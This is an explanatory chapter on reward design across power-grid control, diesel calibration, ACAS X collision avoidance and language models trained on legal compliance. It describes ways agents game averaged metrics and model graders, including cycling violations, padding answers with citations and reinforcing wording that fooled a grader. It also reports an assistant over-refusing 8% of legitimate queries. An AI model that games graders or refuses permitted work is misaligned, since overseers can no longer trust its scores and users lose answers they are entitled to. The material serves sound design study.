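
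Substituting $3\varepsilon_1$ into the formula shows that a minute is beyond BAAL exactly when its compliance factor exceeds $9\varepsilon_1^2$. CPS1 limits the compliance factor's average over a year, and BAAL limits how long it can stay above $9\varepsilon_1^2$, so a simulator only has to calculate the factor once for both.

BAAL replaced an older measure, CPS2, which required the average ACE to stay within a fixed limit in at least 90% of the ten-minute periods in a month. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards in the United States, accepted the change in an order published in the Federal Register (2015). BAL-001-2 is still the version in force. FERC listed it as current in a 2025 filing, and it appears in NBEUB's *reliability standards*, a list from the energy regulator of New Brunswick, Canada, with entries as recent as August 2026.

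### How a good year can hide a bad hour

An authority that spends the whole year at half the permitted average scores 150% on CPS1. If it then spends one hour at ten times the permitted average, its mean over the year's 8,760 hours becomes

$$\frac{8759 \times 0.5 + 10}{8760} \approx 0.501$$

and its score falls only to about 149.9%. An agent rewarded for keeping the annual score above 100% would have almost no reason to prevent that hour.

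An hour at ten times the permitted average violates BAAL, because it is above the limit of nine times and lasts longer than the 30 minutes allowed. But BAAL counts consecutive minutes, and a single minute inside the limit restarts the count. An agent could spend 30 minutes at ten times the permitted average, spend one minute at zero, and repeat. A full day of this would only reduce the score from 150% to 147.5%, and the authority could do it on 19 days of the year and still pass both measures. An agent might run a grid this way if it gained something from it, although no operator would do so on purpose.

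Neither measure penalises a large ACE when the frequency is exactly on schedule. The compliance factor is a product, so it is zero then, and BAAL does not apply. An agent could therefore run a large ACE without losing reward as long as its neighbours held the frequency on schedule, and the unplanned power would flow over other areas' lines. FERC had a related concern when it approved BAAL, and it ordered NERC to report, after two years of operation, on whether swings in ACE and unscheduled flows could push the system past its operating limits. A designer who rewards both measures still needs a separate constraint on flows over the power lines.

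### Controllers trained on CPS1

Tao Yu, Bin Zhou and colleagues made early use of CPS values as a reward in *Q-learning based dynamic optimal CPS control methodology for interconnected power systems* (2009). Their controller uses Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the future reward for each action in each state and updates the estimates from experience. It keeps learning while it operates, but because an untrained agent could disturb the grid, it first goes through a partly supervised learning phase. In two test cases, the controller was more robust and adaptable while still complying with the standards.

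Pushing the CPS score as high as possible takes extra commands to power stations, and each command adds wear, even though a score of 120% meets the standard as well as one of 190%. *Stochastic optimal CPS relaxed control methodology for interconnected power systems* (2011) therefore uses a weighted sum of two reward terms, one for CPS compliance and one for relaxed control. In tests based on the China Southern Power Grid, the controller again met the CPS requirements while regulating less tightly.

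A companion paper, *Stochastic optimal relaxed automatic generation control in non-Markov environment* (2011), addresses the problem of history. Thermal power stations respond slowly, so the result of a command appears many steps later. The controller used Q(λ), a Q-learning variant that passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions, and its state consisted of moving averages of CPS1 and ACE. Operators could adjust *relaxation factors* while it was running to set how closely it followed the CPS requirements. The controller still complied, while sending fewer commands to the power stations and reversing them less often.

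A moving average of recent performance can only partly substitute for the remaining allowance. An authority's CPS1 score covers the past 12 months, and the oldest month drops out at each monthly evaluation, so an agent that had to manage the annual score exactly would need the totals for each of those months. The moving average is probably enough for a controller that only aims to do well every day.

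### Rewarding CPS1 and BAAL together

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent Frequency Control Strategy Based on Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents trained only on CPS values allow clusters of short frequency violations, especially on grids with a lot of wind power. Their reward has one part for each measure:

$$R_1 = -\lambda_1 (ACE - BAAL)^2, \qquad R_2 = -\lambda_2 (200\% - CPS1)^2$$

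The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shift during operation towards whichever measure is performing poorly. The agent estimates the future value of each action separately for the two parts. When these estimates favour different actions, a procedure called Negotiated W-Learning compares how much value each part would lose under the action with the highest estimate for the other, and the agent takes the action that avoids the larger loss.

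They simulated two identical areas with a base capacity of 1,000 megawatts and disturbed the load in one of them by up to 100 megawatts. Three of the four controllers used both measures:

| Controller | Frequency deviation (Hz) | CPS1 | BAAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS1 only | 0.0143 | 196% | 86.4% |
| Both measures, combined after learning | 0.0132 | 197% | 96.2% |
| Both measures in the reward, simple choice of action | 0.0129 | 199% | 97.2% |
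| Both measures in the reward, Negotiated W-Learning | 0.0064 | 200% | 98.5% |

The four controllers have nearly equal CPS1 scores but differ in the BAAL column. Most of the improvement comes from including BAAL at all, since even the weakest of the three joint controllers gained almost ten points. Negotiated W-Learning mainly reduced the frequency deviation, and it took almost 80% longer to train than the CPS1-only agent.

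Zhang and colleagues measured these figures and recorded a simulated stretch in which the CPS1-only agent stayed out of bounds for longer than their time limit. They argued for their claims about wind power and about frequency quality over all timescales, but did not measure them. The simulated disturbances were artificial load swings with a 20-minute period, and no run came near the 12 months that CPS1 covers. The BAAL percentages do not establish compliance either, because NERC's rule depends on how many consecutive minutes are out of bounds. The paper instead describes BAAL as a limit on a 30-minute mean.

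Taken literally, both formulas also penalise good performance. $R_1$ is highest when ACE is exactly at the limit, so an area with no error would score worse than one on the edge of a violation. In $R_2$, the squared term penalises minutes that score above 200%, which happens when an area's error helps to correct the frequency. NERC counts these minutes as a credit. A designer using this approach should penalise only ACE beyond the limit and put no penalty on high CPS1 scores.

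### Covering the short term

The simplest remedy for a long average is a second reward term with a short window, as in the joint grid controllers. Sometimes regulators already set a short-window limit, as in the American standards for nitrogen dioxide in outdoor air, which include a one-hour limit as well as an annual one. European law sets no one-minute NOx limit for cars, so an engine designer would have to choose the window and the value, and should base them on how quickly the harm occurs. The agent also needs to observe the short-window average, for the same reason that it needs to observe the remaining allowance.

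A cap on peaks is easier to implement because each step can be checked without a record of earlier ones. It would have ruled out the momentary NOx peaks that Kampmeier and colleagues' diesel agent offset with cleaner driving elsewhere. But a cap treats a harmless one-second spike like the start of a long violation. It can also be impossible to meet during a cold start, so the designer may need a looser cap for the first few minutes.

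Random start times prevent an agent from exploiting the boundary between two averaging periods. If a standard allows 6 grams in each clock hour, an agent controlling a car can emit 6 grams in the last ten minutes of one hour and another 6 in the first ten minutes of the next. Both hours are legal, although the car has emitted 12 grams in 20 minutes. An agent that can see its remaining allowance is especially likely to do this, because it loses whatever it has not used by the end of the hour. If each training run measures the hour from a random moment that the agent cannot observe, the agent does not know where the boundary is and must keep every 60-minute stretch within the limit. But hiding the start also hides the remaining allowance, which makes the agent overcautious again. Showing the agent its emissions over the past hour mostly avoids this, because that total is useful wherever the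 measured hour begins.

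## Combining several official metrics and setting their weights

European law limits a diesel car to 80 milligrams of NOx and 4.5 milligrams of particulate matter per kilometre. Inspectors check each limit separately, so the law sets no rate for trading one pollutant off against the other. A designer who combines both in one reward has to choose such a rate, because many engine settings reduce one pollutant and increase the other. The designer sets it through the reward's weights, which are a matter of judgement even when every metric is official.

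### Why limits are a poor source of weights

An obvious shortcut is to divide each quantity by its limit and add the results, so that a car exactly at both limits scores 2. This treats 1 milligram of particulates as equal to about 18 milligrams of NOx, a ratio no legislator chose. The ratio can also change when neither pollutant has become more or less harmful. If better catalysts led the European Union to halve the NOx limit, a milligram of particulates would count as only about 9 milligrams of NOx, and a retrained agent would accept more soot to avoid the same amount of NOx.

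Dividing each metric by its limit is still a reasonable way to put different units on a similar scale before tuning. It would have helped with Shamseldein's grid reward, which gave a hertz and a megawatt the same weight. Evidence of harm is a better basis for the weights. Some governments publish estimates of how much damage a tonne of each pollutant does, although this depends on how many people breathe the exhaust.

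### Weighted sums, constraints and priority orders

Suppose an engine has three possible settings, with these invented results:

| Setting | NOx (mg/km) | Particulates (mg/km) | Fuel (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 2.0 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 3.0 | 61 |
| C | 20 | 5.0 | 62 |

Dividing each pollutant by its limit and adding the results gives 1.42 for A, 1.42 for B and 1.36 for C, where lower is better. C scores best even though it breaks the particulate limit, because its low NOx makes up for the excess. A higher particulate weight solves that problem, but no weight makes B score best. C is best as long as a milligram of particulates counts as less than about 19 milligrams of NOx, and A is best above that. A designer who wants B, the compromise, has to change something other than the weights.

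With constraints, low NOx cannot offset excess particulates. If both limits are constraints and the reward is fuel economy, the agent rejects C and chooses A, the most economical legal setting. However, constraints don't specify what the agent should do when it can't meet all of them, as might happen on a cold morning. Its behaviour then depends on which constraint's multiplier grows faster.

A priority order covers that case. The designer ranks the requirements, and the agent satisfies the first before it considers the second. If NOx ranks above particulates, the agent meets the NOx limit and gets as close to the particulate limit as it can. The designer doesn't have to choose a number but must still judge which requirement comes first, and European law does not rank NOx above particulates either.

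Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, turned such a ranking into a reward. Their method, hierarchical potential-based reward shaping, sorts requirements into safety, then the target (the task itself), then comfort. In one of their examples, a car must not hit the walls, must complete a lap and should satisfy five comfort requirements, such as gentle steering. Each requirement receives a score between 0 and 1 at every step, and the scores combine into

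$$\Phi = S + S \cdot T + S \cdot T \cdot (C_1 + C_2 + C_3 + C_4 + C_5)$$

where $S$ is the safety score, $T$ is progress towards the target and each $C$ is a comfort score. When $S$ is 0, nothing else counts. Comfort counts for little at the start of the lap, when $T$ is near 0, and for more as the car nears the finish. In an ordinary weighted sum, the weights would stay the same throughout.

The agent's reward at each step is a basic reward for reaching the target, plus the change in $\Phi$ since the previous step. Over a whole run, these changes add up to the difference between the last value of $\Phi$ and the first. Berducci and colleagues prove that adding them to the basic reward does not affect which policy is best. But the basic reward does not include comfort, so by the same proof the best policy need not drive comfortably. The comfort terms can only influence which of the good policies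 training finds.

In experiments on eight simulated tasks, that influence was enough to make the agents' behavior more comfortable without hand-tuned weights. The agents gave up comfort when it conflicted with safety or the target. The method also worked on small real racing cars. Still, a designer who has to guarantee a comfort requirement should make it a constraint. The ranking also doesn't fully remove the problem of weights, because all five comfort requirements count equally by default.

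Strict priority for safety also becomes absurd when safety is a matter of probability, because any tiny reduction in risk then outranks everything else. Rosenkrans reports an aviation example in *ACAS X* (2014) from Michael Castle, an engineer working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A collision-avoidance system could, in theory, be perfectly safe if it alerted pilots all the time, long before any encounter, but nobody could fly with it.

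### ACAS X: one cost for collisions and alerts

The designers of ACAS X had to solve the problem Castle described. This software tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed its logic for the FAA as a successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners worldwide must carry. TCAS follows many handwritten rules that are hard to change. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* that version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it changed little.

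Aviation already had an accepted way to measure the safety of such systems. A *near mid-air collision* occurs when two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The *risk ratio* compares its probability with and without the system:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near-collision with the system})}{P(\text{near-collision without it})}$$

A system that prevents every near-collision scores 0, and one that makes no difference scores 1. The numerator includes near-collisions that the system causes, for example by sending a pilot down towards an aircraft that would have passed safely below.

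The risk ratio takes no account of unnecessary alerts, so the designers had to count those as well. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, wrote the cost of an encounter as

$$c = C + \lambda A$$

where $C$ is 1 if a near-collision occurs, $A$ is 1 if the system alerts, and both are otherwise 0. Castle's illustration gave an alert a hundredth of the weight of a near-collision, so $\lambda$ is 0.01. An alert is then worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. Suppose the risk is 3% without an alert and 0.5% with one. The expected cost is 0.03 without the alert and 0.015 with it, so the system alerts. If the risks are 0.8% and 0.1%, the costs are 0.008 and 0.011, and the system stays silent.

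ACAS X's designers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, with states defined by quantities such as relative altitude, vertical speeds and time to closest approach, and estimate how likely each state is to follow another. A computer then finds the best action in every state by *dynamic programming* rather than by trial and error. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains the method. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where the near-collision states are known, and works back one step at a time. At each step, it records the action with the lowest total penalty for each state. This total is the action's own penalty plus the average penalty of the states that might follow, weighted by their probabilities.

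The result is a table that the aircraft checks once a second. In one of Castle's examples, staying silent had a cost of 0.8 and telling the pilot to level off had a cost of 0.1, so the system told the pilot to level off. In 2012, calculating the whole table took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. This is planning with a known model, but choosing the costs is the same problem as choosing the weights of a reward. Planning makes that problem easier to study because a bad result is more likely to come from the costs or the model than from incomplete training.

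In their 2010 report, Kochenderfer and colleagues note that people may find it hard to say how large the relative penalty for an alert should be. They suggest computing the best logic for many values of $\lambda$, plotting safety against alerts, and picking the value that reaches the required level of safety. In their simplified simulation, about 80% of encounters ended safely when the penalty was so high that the system never issued an alert. With a very low penalty, 99% ended safely, but the system alerted far too often. They also prove that for each $\lambda$, no other logic with the same alert rate has fewer near-collisions. The plot therefore shows every trade-off worth considering, and people can choose between outcomes instead of abstract weights.

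### Nine rounds of tuning

The real cost function needed many more terms than $\lambda$, including separate costs for starting, strengthening and reversing an alert, and a small reward for ending it. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. In each round, the team simulated ACAS X and TCAS on the same encounters, listed where ACAS X did worse, and changed the costs that seemed responsible. The team required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every metric. They therefore used the weights only to meet a list of requirements, each of which pilots and regulators could discuss separately.

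Near-collisions are too rare to count in recorded flights, so the team estimated the risk ratio by generating millions of encounters from a statistical model of US airspace, based on nine months of radar data. To evaluate alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy areas around airports.

| Compared with TCAS | First round | Ninth round |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | Lower | 59% lower |
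| All alerts | Fewer | 59% fewer |
| Disruptive climb and descend alerts | More | 28% fewer |
| Reversals of an earlier instruction | Nearly five times as many | About two-thirds fewer |
| Instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |

ACAS X's final risk ratio was 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. ACAS X was already safer in the first round, and it would have passed an evaluation that covered only safety and the total number of alerts. But for the first three rounds it issued more climb and descend instructions than TCAS, and these are the most disruptive alerts because the pilot has to leave the planned altitude. The team raised the general penalty for an alert and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's vertical speed and the advised one. Over the next six rounds, milder instructions, such as levelling off, replaced many of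 the climbs and descents.

The system did worse on reversals. In one simulated encounter from the first round, it reversed its instruction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team increased the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. An infinite penalty acts as a strict rule, so the final design combines a weighted sum with rules of this kind.

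Holland and colleagues report an overall reduction in alerts of 59% in the abstract and summary table, but 50% in the discussion of results. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because they also report reductions of 62% for major airlines, 64% for regional airlines and 52% for business jets, and an average of these can't be as low as 50%.

A more serious concern is that the recorded encounters included only those in which TCAS had issued an alert. The data therefore omitted any alerts that ACAS X would have issued when TCAS did not, so the reduction may look larger than it would be across all flights.

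ACAS X also failed the team's own rule on one metric, because it strengthened its alerts 6% more often than TCAS. The team accepted this as a consequence of starting with the mildest instruction that seemed safe. TCAS often starts with a stronger instruction and then weakens it. It eased off from a climb or descent more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 for ACAS X. The team's explanation is reasonable, but they still had to decide which shortfalls mattered.

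An earlier version had a larger shortfall. In 2012 Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that it issued 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached closely spaced parallel runways. The designers had not included such approaches in the model they used for optimisation, and later calculated a separate table for these approaches.

### Approval and the European evaluation

ACAS X has since become an official standard itself, so the trade-offs its designers chose are now part of the rules for other companies' equipment. An FAA approval standard for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, took effect in February 2020, and in March 2022 the agency stopped accepting new applications under the equivalent TCAS standard, according to FAA slides. EUROCAE, the European avionics standards body, published a revised specification, *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo Functionality* (2023). EASA, the European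 Union's aviation safety agency, then proposed in *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024) to let aircraft use either system. By April 2025, EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) listed TCAS II version 7.1 and ACAS Xa/Xo as the only systems mandated in Europe.

Before ACAS Xa was approved, EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management, tested it on simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours (*European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report*, 2022). ACAS Xa was 16–24% safer than TCAS when pilots followed their instructions, and about 47% safer when one pilot ignored them. These gains are smaller than the American figure of 59%, but the encounters and the version of the logic were different.

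The European study also found about 60% fewer alerts. It included every recorded encounter in which either system would have alerted, so the reduction does not come from studying only the cases where TCAS had alerted.

ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS in some respects. It alerted in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS, although the encounters it missed all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and missing them did not reduce safety in simulations. TCAS was slightly safer between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system. ACAS Xa also caused more departures of over 300 feet from the planned altitude. EUROCONTROL still recommended approval, because it required only that the new system be no worse on average and not seriously worse in any area.

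This rule is looser than matching TCAS on every metric, and probably more realistic. A new system judged on thirty metrics will rarely beat an old one on all of them, and requiring it to could block a large safety gain because of a trivial loss elsewhere. But the evaluators have to decide which losses count as serious, preferably before they see the results. They should also check who bears the losses, since the average can improve while a group of people ends up worse off.

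Some rules are not part of the trade-off. Both TCAS and ACAS Xa suppress climb and descend instructions near the ground. After an airliner and a military helicopter collided over the Potomac in Washington in January 2025, the FAA's programme manager told investigators that either system would have given only a traffic alert, FlightGlobal reported a year later. Changing the penalty for a near-collision would not have helped, because the low-altitude rule overrides the table. A prototype for helicopters would have warned the helicopter's crew of the traffic 73 seconds before the collision. In early 2026, a bill pressing the FAA to plan for wider use of ACAS X was awaiting enactment.

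### A diesel calibration with three hand-set weights

The ACAS X team had more than a year, dozens of metrics and an older system to beat, which is more than most reward designers have. The diesel project by Kampmeier and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University is more typical, because its reward had only three terms, for NOx, soot and boost-pressure error. The agent adjusted only the target for how much air enters the cylinders. A lower target makes the engine recirculate more exhaust gas, which cools combustion and reduces NOx, but too little air leaves fuel partly burned and produces soot.

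A production engine takes this target from a map, which is a table indexed by engine speed and fuel quantity. The researchers started with a deliberately poor map and let the agent add small corrections, an approach called *residual reinforcement learning*. After each round of training, they wrote the best agent's corrections into the map and started the next round from the updated version. The result is an ordinary table that engineers can inspect, so the car doesn't need to run a neural network.

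The agent trained on a real control unit connected to a simulated car, always on the same 431-second stretch of the European test cycle. It drove this stretch 2,463 times over five rounds, which took 295 hours of driving and another 116 hours of computation. Training reduced the engine's NOx emissions from 3.5–4 grams per drive to 1.05 grams, with soot emissions of 0.345 grams.

The best agent outscored the manufacturer's calibration by only 0.7%, and a high enough soot weight would have put the manufacturer ahead. No agent matched the manufacturer on both pollutants. The researchers suggest that this was partly because their reward also penalised errors in boost pressure, which the manufacturer may have tolerated. They judged the production calibration by a formula that its engineers had never tried to maximise. The result is good evidence that the method can bring a poor map close to production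 quality with little human work, which was the purpose of the study, but only weak evidence that the new calibration is better.

The reward used emissions measured before the catalyst, so the right weights also depend on how much of each pollutant the exhaust system removes. Suppose a gram of soot from the tailpipe does ten times as much harm as a gram of NOx. If a warm exhaust system removes 99% of the soot and 90% of the NOx, a gram of each leaving the engine does equal harm, and the two should have equal weights. If the catalyst is cold and removes no NOx, but the system still removes 99% of the soot, soot should have a tenth of the weight of NOx. In this example the right ratio changes tenfold during a single drive, but the study used constant weights.

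The researchers chose the best agent by its training reward. The simulation already modeled the catalyst and the particulate filter, so they could perhaps have used tailpipe emissions at least for this choice.

### Why agents sacrifice what the reward leaves out

Setting a weight too low leads to a poor trade-off, and leaving a quantity out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Suppose a designer has 12 units of a resource to divide among three aims. People value each aim by the natural logarithm of the amount it receives, so the first units matter most. The reward is the sum of these values for only two of the aims.

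| Each measured aim | Omitted aim | Reward | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2.20 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.95 | 0.1 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 5.995 | 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

The reward and the total value both rise through the second row, so early results look encouraging. After that, the reward keeps rising while the total value falls. The last step adds less than 0.02 to the reward but lowers the total value by 2.3, because the agent will give up any amount of unmeasured value for even a tiny increase in the reward.

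Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, people care about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and the reward covers only some of them. They give conditions under which continued optimisation makes the total value arbitrarily low, whichever attributes the reward omits. The result depends on this competition, because omitting a quantity does no harm if it improves along with a rewarded one. This is why rewarding faster traffic could also reduce its CO2 emissions.

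They also show that two changes can improve outcomes. The first is to make the reward cover the whole state, for example by discouraging changes to anything it does not otherwise cover. Kampmeier and colleagues' method had a similar effect because the agent could make only small corrections to an existing map, which may help explain why fuel use stayed level without a fuel term in the reward. The second is to let people revise the reward as they see its results, as the ACAS X team did when it added a penalty for disruptive instructions. This works only if people also measure things that the reward leaves out. If the team had not counted reversals separately, it could have missed a fivefold increase in them.

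Economists had studied the same problem in employees. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker who divides effort between tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, teachers have a reason to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary may be better than a bonus, even when the employer can measure some of the work well. More generally, the best bonus for one task is smaller when competing tasks are harder to measure.

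A fixed salary works because most teachers care about teaching anyway. A reinforcement-learning agent has no such motive, so it would learn nothing useful from a constant reward. The advice about bonuses still applies. If a car has an accurate NOx sensor and a poor soot sensor, a large weight on NOx encourages the agent to produce soot that the sensor misses. The designer should then reduce the NOx weight or limit how far the agent can lower the air target, even though the NOx measurement is accurate.

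## Rewarding language models for following written rules

Unlike a car's NOx emissions, a chatbot's compliance with a privacy law cannot be measured with an instrument. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, requires companies to keep personal data secure at a level "appropriate to the risk". To reward a language model for following such a rule, a designer needs a *grader* to judge whether the model's answers comply. The grader can be a program that checks fixed rules, a second language model, or a group of experts with a rubric (a written list of criteria). In each case, training steers the model toward answers the grader scores highly, so the grader's verdict becomes the proxy for compliance.

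### What graders miss

A program is cheap to run and applies rules consistently, but it catches only violations that someone can define exactly. *ToolRLA* (2026) describes a financial assistant whose reward included a rule-based compliance check. The check caught explicit violations but missed implied recommendations and soft forecasts. The developers therefore took 2,500 sensitive customer queries, generated four to six answers to each, and had two compliance officers judge them. A third officer settled disagreements. The developers then trained the assistant to prefer the answers the officers had chosen.

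At first this made the assistant refuse 8% of queries it should have answered. An assistant can avoid giving illegal advice by refusing to answer, just as an air traffic agent can keep aircraft apart by leaving them on the ground. The developers reduced this rate to 1.5% by adding about 300 examples that ranked a helpful answer above an overcautious one, and by keeping the model closer to its earlier version.

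A second language model can judge wording that fixed rules can't capture. *AdaGuard* (2026) trains such a grader by reinforcement learning to give a separate verdict for each policy, and to reason at length only about the policies it marks as difficult. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliable model graders are in law by having them pick the better answer in each of 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 86.85% of the time, or 91.81% when it could see a reference answer. A model specialised in law did slightly worse than a general model of the same size.

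Some of these errors may reflect real disagreement, because the human annotators agreed with each other only about 80% of the time in a blind check. But the benchmark is easier than real training would be, because the researchers kept only pairs with a clear gap in quality and dropped those where the human check contradicted the automatic score.

Even a small error rate can do a lot of damage in training. Many developers use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to one question and training favours those that score above the group's average. Each answer's advantage is

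$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a grader wrongly approves 5% of the answers that break a rule, and the model writes eight answers that all break it. If the grader's errors are independent, the chance that at least one answer passes is $1 - 0.95^8$, or about 34%. If exactly one passes, its advantage is +2.65, against −0.38 for each of the others, so training strongly reinforces whatever wording fooled the grader.

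*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes to avoid this by translating law into a formal language, so that a proof checker can supply the reward. It is very hard to get an invalid proof past a proof checker, but the checker can't verify that the translation captured what the law means. Somebody would also still have to define "appropriate" before the checker could use it.

### A model trained on three laws

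The most direct test of named laws as a reward comes from Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*. They used the GDPR, the EU's AI Act and HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of medical records. Their data contained 6,348 short descriptions of events, of which they kept a fifth for testing. Training had four steps:

1. For each event, the model had to say whether the law prohibits it, permits it or does not apply.
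2. A much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, reasoned through the training cases, and the researchers kept the responses that passed an automatic check.
3. They trained a smaller model, OpenThinker-7B, to imitate this reasoning.
4. They trained it further by reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm. The reward was 1 for the right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, however good the reasoning was.

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on the test cases:

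| Model | GDPR | HIPAA | AI Act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, on which OpenThinker-7B is based | 88.1 | 76.7 | 47.2 | 70.7 |
| OpenThinker-7B before legal training | 87.3 | 81.4 | 70.5 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.7 | 87.7 | 81.2 | 86.5 |
| OpenThinker-7B after imitation | 91.7 | 86.0 | 84.3 | 87.4 |
| OpenThinker-7B after reinforcement learning | 92.2 | 88.4 | 84.3 | 88.3 |

The paper's headline gain of 17.64 points is measured from Qwen2.5-7B, and the compliance reward contributed less than one point of it. The small models' HIPAA scores are consistent with a test set of 43 cases, in which case the last gain in the HIPAA column would be one more correct verdict. When the researchers repeated the procedure on six other models, reinforcement learning raised the average score of three and lowered that of the other three. Without the imitation step, the reward improved one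 model's AI Act score by 20 points, so it can be effective, but after imitation there was little left for it to improve.

The cases have weaknesses. They come from *PrivaCI-Bench*, which Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) built only for evaluation. Its 2,462 GDPR violations are real cases, but its lawful examples are mainly companies' privacy policies and invented scenarios. A model that always answered "prohibited" would score about 78%. A model might do better without knowing any law if it could tell a report of an offence from a company's description of its own practices.

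No AI Act cases existed yet, so Li and colleagues followed 3,000 possible routes through an online compliance questionnaire and had GPT-4o write a story for each. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, runs the questionnaire, though Li and colleagues call it official. For the AI Act, the reward measured agreement with the questionnaire's answers.

The reward also depends only on how the model judges other people's conduct. A model might correctly say that a company broke the GDPR and still reveal someone's personal data when a user asks for it.

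### New scenarios under the same laws

Hu, Li and colleagues did not test on a law left out of training. They did test on other legal tasks, and the score on LegalBench, a broad set of American legal questions, rose from 63.5% to 72.5%, which suggests that some of the training carried over.

In a later paper from the same group, *Safety Compliance* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025), training on the old cases hardly helped with new scenarios, even though the laws were the same. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the 2,696 scenarios, which were about language models and based on the articles of the GDPR and the AI Act. Half were violations, so guessing would score 50%. An 8-billion-parameter version of Context Reasoner scored 57.2% on the AI Act and 62.9% on the GDPR, while Qwen3-8B, with no such training, scored 56.4% and 65.4%.

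The researchers then trained a new model, Compliance Reasoner, on half of the scenarios. After an imitation stage, they used GRPO with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \left(R_{\text{comply}} + \tfrac{1}{9}\right)$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the answer has the required layout and $R_{\text{comply}}$ is 1 if the verdict is right. Both are otherwise 0. A right verdict in the right layout earns 10/9 and a wrong one earns 1/9, while a right verdict in the wrong layout earns nothing.

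The new model scored 66.9% on the AI Act and 77.3% on the GDPR, with reinforcement learning contributing 3.2 and 1.6 points. On the AI Act's chapter on prohibited practices, which matters most for safety, it scored only 54.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. It had scored 59.2% on that chapter after imitation, though the drop could be chance.

The labels may be part of the problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote each scenario to be either a violation or lawful, but when asked to judge them, it matched the intended verdicts only 59% of the time for the AI Act and 64% for the GDPR. Three doctoral students rated a sample highly for its fit with the law, but this did not test whether they would reach the same verdicts independently. The test scores also don't show how the trained model handles unseen rules, because each legal provision had one violation and one lawful scenario, and the random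 split could put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

### Answers that look compliant

A grader that counts simple features of legal writing, such as citations, is easy to satisfy. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model on a deliberately crude reward for citations, legal jargon and length. On 320 yes-or-no questions, the share of correct answers fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the share of answers in the required form fell from 90% to 11%.

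The responses had grown until they hit the length limit, which cut off the final line where the answer belonged. A longer limit might have recovered many of the answers, but Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had also learned to avoid giving a definite answer. All the case names they checked in a sample of the trained model's responses had a plausible form, so finding any invented ones would have required searching a case database.

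A more sensible reward failed in a similar way. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, rewarded a model for the share of its citations that matched real statutes, alongside its rewards for correct answers. That share rose from 0.542 to 0.934, but the score for applying the right statutes rose only from 0.667 to 0.669. The model had learned to repeat citations, and the number per answer rose from 3.18 to 12.46. An answer that cites two real statutes and two invented ones scores 0.5, but mentioning each real statute five more times raises the score to 12/14, or 0.86, with both invented statutes still there.

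To stop the repetition, the researchers dropped the citation reward once it no longer improved results on a separate set of questions. Answers then averaged 4.27 citations, and the statute score was slightly higher, at 0.681. Counting each statute only once would also stop the repetition, though a model could still pad its answers with real but irrelevant laws.

Rewarding only the final answer avoids these tricks but leaves the model's reasoning unchecked. In *LexReward* (2026), a rule-based reward of this kind improved final answers, while the quality of the legal basis stagnated or declined. A learned grader that scored style, legal elements and the chain of reasoning did better, raising the average for legal elements by about 6 points over imitation alone. This is a good reason to grade the reasoning as well, but doing so gives the model more ways to exploit the grader.

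### Official texts as sources of principles

A designer can also take broad principles from an official text without asking for a legal verdict. Anthropic did this in its 2023 "constitution" for its chatbot Claude, which drew principles from sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. As Fortune (2026) explains, the model used the principles during training to criticise and revise its own responses. It also chose between pairs of responses, and these choices were used to train the reward. One principle, adapted from the Declaration's first article, was to choose the response that most supported freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood.

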